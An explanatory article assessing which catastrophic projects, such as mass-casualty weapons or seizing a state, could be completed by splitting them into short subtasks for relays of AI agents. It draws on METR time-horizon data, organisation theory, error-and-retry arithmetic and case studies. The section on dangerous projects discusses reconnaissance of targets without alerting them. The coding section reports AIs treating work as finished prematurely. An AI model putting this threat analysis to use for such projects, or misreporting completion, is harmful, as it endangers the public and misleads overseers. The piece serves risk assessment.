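# Which Catastrophic Tasks Resist Being Split into Short, Independent AI Subtasks

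## What does it mean to split a dangerous project into short AI subtasks?

Decomposition, or splitting, means dividing a project into subtasks that different workers can do separately and then combining the results. This matters for AI risk because an AI system may be reliable only on tasks that would take a skilled person hours, while the projects that cause most concern, such as making a weapon capable of mass killing or seizing control of a state, would take a team of experts months or years. That limit protects against such projects only to the extent that they can't be completed by combining many short AI runs, and it probably protects more against some catastrophes than others.

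"Catastrophic" here means either mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over society. Current warnings include both. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine treats that timing as an outlier, even among people who share the worry.

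### How long a task can an AI do?

The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes, and the AI typically works several times faster on the tasks it completes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

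According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the organisation updates as it tests new models, the measurement starts with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to the model in six separate runs. The model works inside a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools and manages each step of the work. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve can take the form

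p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success and β sets how steeply the curve falls. At t = h the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, t has to shrink to h × (1/4)^(1/β), so if β is 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks can succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When a project is split into subtasks, rerunning a subtask therefore helps only if the model's results on it vary.

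Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success is about 4 hours on METR's chart, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam).

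The warning comes from a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those; the other times are estimates. If a model solves nearly every task in the suite, its time horizon has no clear upper bound. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling rate changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate (a doubling about every 131 days since 2023, by METR's estimate) is therefore better established than any particular horizon.

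METR's further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. Some abilities kept to the exponential trend, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models now available, which Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from an internal Anthropic capability index.

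Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AIs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for the AIs was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This suggests that cutting a project's five-hour pieces into half-hour pieces makes them a good deal easier for an AI, but that cutting those into three-minute pieces gains very little.

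The figures are lower on real work. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, in which its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they delegated as the models improved. Naam, using data from inside the companies, estimates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward correction for unclear assignments and faulty tools.

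Part of the gap arises because METR's two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, while someone who already knows the project might need a fraction of that time. But the gap is still large, which is evidence against treating METR's hours as hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work.

### A relay of short-term workers

METR's definition of a task already excludes work that splits trivially. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Most large projects contain both kinds of work, and the disagreement is about how much of each.

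Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that people can almost always split even projects that take longer than a year, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, into subtasks that do not require full global context, though that context often helps. He made this argument as part of his t-AGI framework, which places artificial general intelligence (AGI) on a scale instead of the usual single threshold. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do them. A one-minute AGI would beat experts at answering questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI at problem sets and short articles, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects or carrying out medium-term plans. The scale ends with a one-year AGI, which would beat people at basically everything.

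Ngo was writing about projects longer than a year, divided into pieces that could each last for months. His claim may not hold if the same project is divided into tasks that each take an afternoon, and some of his other remarks suggest it might not. He thought coherence over time was a very difficult problem that humans still struggle with. He also observed that the best plans often consist of trying something, seeing what happens and trying again, and nobody can divide all of such a plan into subtasks before it begins.

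Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had argued that AIs could already do software work that would take people months or more, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. In a 2026 online exchange, a commenter replied that the length of the whole job might be the wrong measure and proposed a sharper test. The commenter asked for what T an unlimited supply of humans could solve the task if each of them worked on it for only T hours.

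That T is the project's decomposed time horizon, the shortest shift for which a relay of human workers, each leaving after T hours, could still finish. It can be far shorter than the project itself. The commenter's example was rewriting an existing program that already has a full set of tests. Each newcomer picks a failing test, studies how the original program behaves, fixes that one failure, runs the other tests to check that nothing else broke, and leaves. The whole job might take one programmer months or a year, but people who each stay a few days could plausibly finish it. Greenblatt agreed that a decomposed horizon of a few days was reasonably likely for tasks of this sort.

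Greenblatt amended the test by capping total labour at about 100 times what the task would normally require. With unlimited labour, the test becomes uninformative, because a large enough crowd can get through a great deal by blind trial and error. In his version, an AI has a decomposed horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a relay whose members each work for a week before being replaced.

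The cap leaves room for long handovers. Suppose a project normally takes L hours, each shift lasts T hours, and each newcomer spends r of those hours catching up. Every shift then moves the work forward by T − r hours, so the relay needs L/(T − r) shifts and L × T/(T − r) hours of labour in total. Take a project of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, with eight-hour shifts of which six are spent catching up. The relay needs 1,000 shifts and 8,000 hours of labour, which is four times the normal amount but far below the cap of 200,000 hours. It would exceed the cap only if catching up took more than 99% of every shift. So, leaving aside mistakes that pass from one shift to the next, the time spent on handovers will seldom make a relay fail. A relay fails when a newcomer cannot absorb the state of the project within one shift, or when nobody can write that state down.

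Greenblatt gave reasons to think AIs suit such relays better than people do. He thought they might soon be especially good, perhaps superhuman, at leaving notes for other copies of themselves and picking up a project from limited context. He also thought they were already extremely good, relative to humans, at understanding a complicated situation if it was written down reasonably clearly. A test based on imagined human workers would then underestimate a relay of AIs, but only on projects whose state can be written down.

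He also applied this to forecasting, arguing that an AI with a decomposed horizon of a week could speed up AI research a lot. An ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less, because the decomposed measure is based on the assumption that week-long stints add up to something larger. He left open how much heavily divided labour can achieve on the tasks that matter most. The commenter likewise thought the hard question was how much work slows down when people cut it into pieces of a given size.

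In a relay of AIs, the orchestrator is the person or program that divides the project, hands out the subtasks and combines the results. The scaffold gives each run its tools, notes and tests, and can start further runs. The two overlap in practice. Greenblatt, for example, described his own scaffold as mostly just doing task decomposition. Human orchestrators are already common. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen, according to iXBT. Researchers in post-training and safety said that people had come up with all the main ideas behind the company's newest models, while the agents helped to carry them out. When such a project succeeds, it is evidence of what the agents and their orchestrator can do together, but it does not show what the agents could do without an expert in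 charge.

### Short, independent and checkable

People often conflate three properties of a subtask when they argue about splitting projects. A subtask is short if a skilled person would finish it quickly. It is independent if the worker needs only brief written instructions, not the history of the rest of the project. It is checkable if someone can test the result quickly and with few resources, without redoing the work.

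A task often has one of these properties without the others. Answering one message in a long negotiation takes minutes, but the right answer may depend on everything the parties have said for months. The rewritten program in the commenter's example is a very long job, but a computer can check most of it quickly. Judging a philosophical argument may require only the argument itself, yet no quick test will settle whether the judgment was right. (Models were worse than people at scoring such arguments in METR's November tests, Newsroom America reports.) Splitting a project into smaller pieces guarantees only that the pieces are short. It can even make them less independent, if it divides a decision that one person ought to make as a whole.

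METR's time horizon is based on tasks that differ mainly in length, which is only one of the three properties. METR designs the tasks to be self-contained, so that people and models can start from the same instructions, and uses tasks that a program can score. A 16-hour horizon therefore describes work that is already independent and checkable, and 125 successful 16-hour runs would not necessarily complete a 2,000-hour project.

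Witkin's *Against the METR graph* takes this objection much further, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will bring mass automation or existential danger. It relies partly on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks are scored automatically, which reduces the need for value judgments. None involve competing or coordinating with other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few are punishing. The list doesn't support a conclusion as strong as Witkin's, because the benchmark could measure performance on tidy work well and still be uninformative about messier work. But dangerous projects involve a lot of messier work.

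Three features seem likely to make such projects hard to split, and any one of them may be enough if it affects a bottleneck step, a step the project cannot succeed without. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice or from one another and cannot fully write down, so even careful instructions may omit what the worker needs. A live adversary, an opponent who watches the work and changes the situation in response, can make a subtask's instructions obsolete before anyone finishes carrying them out. Other work needs coherent judgment, decisions that must fit with earlier and later ones for reasons that are not all written down.

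## What makes a task easy or hard to split?

A project splits easily when its parts need little information from one another, and when someone can catch a failed part before it spoils the rest. Organisation theorists and programmers studied how information flows between parts decades before AI agents existed, and elementary probability explains much of how errors affect the whole project.

### Parts that barely interact

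Herbert Simon described the easy case in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak, though not zero. One of his examples was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Heat evens out quickly between cubicles and slowly between rooms. In the short run the rooms barely affect each other, and in the long run each room is affected only by the others' average temperature. Teams on a nearly decomposable project can likewise work alone for a while and exchange only summaries.

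Simon also told a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds a watch in one go, and if he has to put it down unfinished, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten larger units into a watch. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus finishes about one watch in every 23,000 attempts. Hora finishes nine in ten of his units, and when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. By Simon's estimate, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. Hora's advantage depends on completed units staying usable while he works on others, which is not true of every project.

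Ten years later David Parnas, a computer scientist, asked where the boundaries between parts should go. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* he compared two designs for a small program that produces an alphabetical index. One design followed the order of processing, with separate parts for reading the text, rearranging the lines, sorting them and printing. Every part relied on how the program stored the lines, so changing the storage meant changing every part. In the other design, each part hid one decision that might change, such as the storage format, and the other parts used that part through a short list of commands. A programmer using a part needed to know only its commands. Dividing a project by stages, though the obvious approach, can therefore be a bad choice.

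The same project can be easier or harder to split depending on who divides it. Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020), in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, reviewed several decades of research and found that managers can change how much tasks depend on one another, for instance by training each team member to do the whole job instead of one part. But they point out that older theories assumed a manager who understood the work before it began. In much of today's work, people discover the dependencies only by doing it, so nobody can divide it finely in advance. A group attempting something few people have done would face this problem more than a factory would.

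### What each dependency costs

A project's dependencies form a graph in which each step is a point, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the later worker needs something from the earlier one. With 50 steps there are 1,225 pairs, and if every pair has an arrow, any way of dividing the work cuts many of them. If the steps instead form ten groups of five, with every pair linked inside a group but only one arrow from each group to the next, there are 109 arrows, and only 9 of them cross between groups. An orchestrator that gives each group to one worker then has 9 handovers to arrange.

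James Thompson, a sociologist, sorted dependencies into three types in *Organizations in Action* (1967). In pooled interdependence, the branches of a firm may never deal with one another, so there are no direct dependencies between them. In sequential interdependence, one plant makes parts that another assembles, so the second depends on the first. In reciprocal interdependence, each unit's output is an input for the other, as with an airline's flight operations and its maintenance department. Coordination takes more effort with each type, in that order. According to Raveendran and colleagues, common rules are enough for pooled work, while reciprocal work needs continual feedback and adjustment.

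An orchestrator can assign pooled work immediately and sequential work once the earlier results arrive. For reciprocal work, where two steps each depend on the other, it can give both steps to one worker, which makes the subtask longer, or split the exchange into rounds, which adds a handover each time. The number of rounds may not be known in advance. Pooled subtasks don't need information from each other, but they may still all need to succeed. Thompson observed that a failure in any one branch can endanger the whole firm.

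Each dependency between subtasks adds the effort of telling the next worker what they need to know. Passing on a file of measurements takes almost no effort. Explaining why an earlier worker rejected an obvious approach takes more, and it is impossible if that worker cannot put the reason into words.

In teams of AI agents these costs can be large enough to cancel the benefit of splitting. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, observe that parallel teams often run slower than a single agent, and attribute this to two overheads. Each worker has to rediscover context that the orchestrator already had, and someone has to reconcile the outputs afterwards. When a language model draws the graph, it usually includes the explicit dependencies but overlooks implicit ones, such as naming conventions or overall design decisions, which a single agent would settle as it went along. For a group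 of subtasks that could run at the same time, the comparison is between

one agent: t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

and

a team: (the longest of t₁ … tₙ) + rediscovery + reconciliation

where each t is the time for one subtask. Four ten-minute subtasks take one agent 40 minutes, so a team is faster only if its overheads come to less than 30 minutes.

Lin and colleagues reduced both overheads by starting every worker from a copy of the orchestrator's session and writing down shared conventions before the work began. Across nine tasks, their system finished on average 2.6 times faster than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But each worker carried the project's history, so the subtasks were not independent in the sense of needing only a short brief. AI workers have an advantage over human ones here because a program can copy an agent's entire working context in moments, though this only helps with information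 already in that context.

### Errors, checks and retries

Suppose a project has 50 necessary steps, and a worker has a 98% chance of completing each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of completing all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

Now add a check after each step that catches 90% of failures and never rejects good work, and allow one retry. If p is the chance of success on a single try and c is the share of failures that the check catches, each step succeeds with probability

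q = p + (1 − p) × c × p

Here that is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.98, or 99.76%. The whole project then succeeds 89% of the time with the same worker. It needs only about one extra attempt on average.

After the first retry, improving the check helps more than adding retries. Even with unlimited retries, the project would succeed only about 90% of the time, because the check misses a tenth of failures and those are never retried. With a single retry and a check that catches 99% of failures, it would succeed 97% of the time.

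This works only if each step is easy to check and can be retried. Without an easy check, the project's chance of success falls back to 36%. If 5 of the 50 steps can't be retried, because a failure uses up something scarce or exposes the project, the chance drops from 89% to 81%. That loss is small because each of those steps is 98% reliable. But if a single step has a 50% chance of success and can't be retried, the whole project has at most a 50% chance, however reliable the other 49 steps are.

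The errors also have to differ from one attempt to the next, which is the condition most specific to AI. A second run of the same model may repeat the first run's mistake, whereas a second human worker brings different habits and training. Suppose half of the 2% failure rate comes from steps the model always gets wrong. Retrying doesn't fix those steps, and the project's chance of success drops from 89% to 57%. GPT-5's repeated failures on the same METR tasks suggest that such steps are common. A checker that is another copy of the same model may also miss the mistake and approve the wrong answer.

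### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The arithmetic of 50 equal steps is close to a theory of why AI agents fail on long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, borrowed the idea from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. If h is the length of task on which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance on a task of length t is

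S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. An agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. Its 80% horizon is about a third of its half-life, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth, so an agent with a 16-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

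Under this model, splitting a task does not by itself change the chance of success. Ord notes that this chance depends only on the total human time, so one 60-minute task is exactly as hard as six 10-minute tasks that all have to succeed. For an agent with a 16-hour half-life, each of the 50 steps above, at 98% success, is about 28 minutes of human work. The agent would have a 36% chance of completing the full 23 hours whether or not anyone split the task. Splitting helps only because it lets an orchestrator check a piece and order another attempt.

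The model fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, using one number per agent instead of two. The fit also suggested that the agents rarely recovered from their mistakes, because the model assumes that a task fails as soon as any part of it does. People in the same data did not follow this pattern. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

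Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites a new fit of METR's data to a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

in which s sets the overall scale and κ controls how the failure rate changes. At κ = 1 the rate is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. For every model in the data κ was below 1, typically around 0.6, while for humans it was about 0.37. Agents therefore do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than the half-life model implies, and worse on shorter ones. With κ at 0.6, the agent with the 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 50 seconds.

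If the failure rate does fall during a task, splitting has a drawback that the half-life model leaves out, because each new agent starts in the early stretch where failures are most frequent. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of completing a task, and the task is instead divided equally among ten agents with no checks between them. At κ = 0.6, the chance that all ten succeed is about 18%. The project would need good checks just to get back to 50%.

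The data may not support that reading, however. Ord had already warned in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling failure rate. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 5 hours on the rest. It would succeed on 56% of one-hour tasks, and a single constant failure rate would then give 31% at two hours. The actual average would be 41%, even though the failure rate never changes within any task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this argument precise for time-horizon curves. Researchers cannot tell from a set of tasks of different lengths whether failures become rarer as an agent works or whether some tasks are easier per minute, so they need repeated runs of the same tasks.

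So nobody can yet tell from these curves how much a fresh start lowers the chance of success, or how reliable short pieces are. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and the two give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, as Ord reports. Anyone planning a long chain of short subtasks would need to know the 99% horizon, and would do better to measure it on the subtasks in question.

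### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) shows how far checking can go when every condition is favourable. The experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost never with more. The new experiment used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

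The researchers gave each of the million moves to a separate run of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. Each run received only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. That was enough for it to return the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next run.

For each step the program collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out any answer that was overly long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that both were signs of a confused model. If a run is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the correct answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

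1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The model got around one answer in a thousand wrong, so a million steps without voting would produce about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a wrong decision at each step to about one in a billion, so the whole run would be free of errors about 99.9% of the time. Even a model that was wrong one time in ten would have about a 98% chance of finishing without an error if the required lead were eight votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

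The system solved the puzzle without error. Its formulas assume that errors are independent, which was nearly true. In an advance test, GPT-4.1 mini attempted 10,000 random steps twice and got no step wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few steps had much higher error rates for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspect answers did little to lower the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Meyerson and colleagues warn that on a long task, a single step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin the result.

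Very small steps were essential because voting requires answers that match. Two runs will often agree on a single move but will almost never produce the same sequence of 10,000 moves. By the researchers' formula, subtasks of 10,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as subtasks of one move. Fithian found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AIs than 30-minute tasks, but cutting work into tiny pieces that are no easier can still be worthwhile if it makes the answers simple enough to compare.

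The puzzle is still about as favourable a case for splitting as possible. Every prompt contained a known procedure for solving it. The position of the disks fully describes the situation, so the handover leaves nothing out, and nothing moves between steps. Each step has one right answer under the given strategy, and the models usually found it. A short conventional program could also solve the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they have the insight to make one, and an easy puzzle is a fair choice for that purpose. They have preliminary results on multiplying large numbers from a version in which models also propose and vote on ways to divide the problem. They leave open which important tasks have no such decomposition, or none that anyone could find with reasonable effort.

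The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the number of steps is not in itself an obstacle. We can infer much less from it about a project where most runs of a model would make the same wrong judgment at a few of the steps.

### Slow steps and decisive steps

Splitting a project also speeds it up, but only to a point. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the limit in 1967. If a share f of the work can be spread over N workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the project goes faster by a factor of

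1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

Under Amdahl's law, a project with 90% of its work spread over 1,000 workers finishes 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or 9.9, times faster. Even a million workers would not get it past 10, because the tenth that can't be spread still takes as long as before. If 99% of the work can be spread, 1,000 workers make the project 91 times faster. Real projects do worse, because the law leaves out the time spent on handovers and reconciliation.

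Sequential work limits a project's speed, which people sometimes confuse with its chance of success. A 2,000-hour project that is 10% sequential still takes about 202 hours with a thousand workers, but it gets finished. A bottleneck step limits the chance of finishing at all, even if it takes little time. Waiting a month for concrete to harden delays a building but is unlikely to prevent it, while a ten-minute decision that the workers usually get wrong can make an otherwise complete project fail. Bottlenecks usually matter more for catastrophic risk, because a group willing to wait loses little by being slow. Speed becomes decisive when there is a deadline, or when delay gives someone time to notice and respond.

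Extra workers can sometimes get a project past a bottleneck by making more attempts. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. This helps only if someone can recognise a successful attempt and the failed ones don't spoil the conditions it needs.

### Five questions to ask about a task

Whether a task can still be completed after it is split depends on the answers to five questions. An unfavorable answer matters most at a bottleneck step. For the Towers of Hanoi, all five answers are favorable.

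- Can someone write the brief? Tacit knowledge may make this impossible.
- Can someone check the result cheaply? If the only test is to redo the work, or to wait and see whether the whole project succeeds, errors pass unnoticed into later steps.
- Can the worker try again after a failure? The failed attempt must leave the materials and the opportunity intact, and the next attempt must have a real chance of going differently.
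- Does the situation hold still? It seldom does when there is a live adversary.
- Do later steps depend on reasons that nobody wrote down? A worker who knows what earlier workers decided, but not why, can easily undo it without noticing.

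## Which parts of dangerous projects split well?

Reconnaissance, literature search, code writing and finding software flaws all get mostly favourable answers to these questions. Nearly all the evidence comes from legitimate projects, which need the same kinds of work.

### Reconnaissance and literature search

Reconnaissance, the gathering of facts about organisations, people or systems before acting, splits well. A subtask might cover a single organisation, and the worker needs only a list of questions, because the answers about one organisation seldom depend on those about another. In Thompson's terms, the work is pooled. A second source is usually enough to check a fact, and if one worker finds nothing, another can fill the gap later. This holds as long as the information is public and workers can read it unnoticed. Once a worker has to contact or probe the target, a failed attempt may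 alert it.

In a literature search, each subtask is to find what people have published on one narrow question. Anyone can check the result by comparing its claims with the cited documents. A failed search wastes a little computing time and changes nothing else, so another worker can start again. Omissions are harder to catch than false claims, because only repeating the search can show whether a worker missed an important paper.

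Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team of agents that does this kind of work. A lead agent plans the search, saves the plan and assigns parts of it to subagents, which search separately and return condensed answers. In Anthropic's internal tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. In one test, the agents had to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the search among its subagents, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

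The team also did far more computing. Agents working alone typically used about 4 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, and teams used about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from the extra computing. But a single agent can't use unlimited tokens, because its context (the text it can keep in view at once) is limited. Each subagent starts with an empty context, so splitting the task lets the system read more than any one agent could hold.

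When the lead agent gave its subagents only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. A short text can convey all of that, so the subtasks were still independent. People discovered only by trying the system that the agents chose websites written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Checking whether a citation supports a claim would not catch this, because an unreliable page can still support the claim.

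In June 2025, Anthropic considered teams of parallel agents a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and said that most coding offers fewer truly parallel tasks than research does. Lin and colleagues found in 2026 that parallel teams often run slower than one agent, which suggests that newer models still have the problem. By early 2026, however, teams of agents were writing very large programs, using tests to coordinate much of their work.

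### Writing code

Almost any large technical project needs software, including dangerous ones. Software work splits well into subtasks such as adding one feature, making one repair or fixing one failing test. A computer checks the result by running the tests, often within minutes. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo a bad change and lose only the time it took. They can also stop partway through a project and resume later without losing finished work.

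In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt estimated that public models had a 50% time horizon of somewhere between a month and several years on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need no ideas that aren't already on the internet. This assumes a budget similar to the cost of human labour for the same work. The horizon is around 20 times the models' horizon on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of about 4, and he thought one well over 100 was plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon by METR's measure, so a factor of 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks. He thought the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

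Greenblatt attributed the difference mainly to a loop in which the AI writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes whatever fails, and repeats this until the budget runs out. Several AIs can write tests separately, or one can keep improving them, so that a mistake in the tests is less likely to ruin the project. An AI with poor judgment will make many bad decisions, but few are critical because it can keep correcting its work. The loop needs tests that are easy to write and take few resources to run, and a program the AI can improve a little at a time. It works less well for software that coordinates many processes at once or relies heavily on clever algorithms.

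Greenblatt tried this on two projects he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The AIs completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On one project they matched or nearly beat a large commercial program in some respects, though with bugs and missing features. On the other they seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. He spent an hour or two writing general guidance, much of which he reused on other tasks. After that he mainly reminded the AIs what to prioritise, told them to keep going and asked them to clean up their code.

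The code was of low quality, which Greenblatt blamed largely on the AIs' poor taste, meaning poor judgment in cases that aren't straightforward. The AIs chose the wrong priorities fairly often and tended to treat the work as finished before trying any serious improvement. Many of their mistakes would have been obvious to a person who knew little about the project. Poor taste was also the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small research projects in AI safety, Redwood Research's own field. He often got around it by having the AI work much more thoroughly, which involved a lot of low-value effort. He thought taste was improving substantially more slowly than general agentic ability.

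Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, offers more systematic evidence. An AI must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code, though it can run the original, read the documentation and study sample tests. Its version must produce exactly the same output. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The models had probably seen many of the original programs in training, but memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results, because they recreated several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had apparently memorised.

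The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led early results with 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs. The 19-day run cost $2,600. A single agent worked on each program, so these results are not direct evidence about teams. But on long runs the agent could continue only by replacing its earlier work with a summary, which is similar to a handover.

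### How a check made one large task divisible

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a test at Anthropic in early 2026, in which Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks, the copies used nearly 2,000 sessions, at about $10 each, and produced 100,000 lines of code. Their compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

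Each session continued the work of earlier ones with no memory of them, and spent a good deal of time reading the notes they had left. No agent coordinated the others. An agent claimed a task by putting a small file in a shared folder, and usually took whatever problem seemed most obvious next. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the tests and their feedback, because agents with a flawed test would solve the wrong problem.

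While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Compiling the kernel was harder to split because it is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so running 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler he could trust. A new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the fault was among them, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC instead.

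Suppose the new compiler mishandles 1% of files. A kernel with thousands of files will almost never work, and its failure reveals little about which files are at fault. A random selection of 50 files has about a 40% chance of containing a bad one. If it does, an agent can find the bad file in about six attempts by repeatedly halving the selection. Agents with different selections will mostly find different bugs, so all 16 can work at once.

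A more informative check had turned the same kernel from one task into many. Some dependencies remained, because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the project needed a further search to find them. The method also depended on a finished compiler that could stand in for any part of the new one. A group making something that doesn't yet exist would have no such substitute, so the compiler project is better evidence about copying known technology than about inventing new technology.

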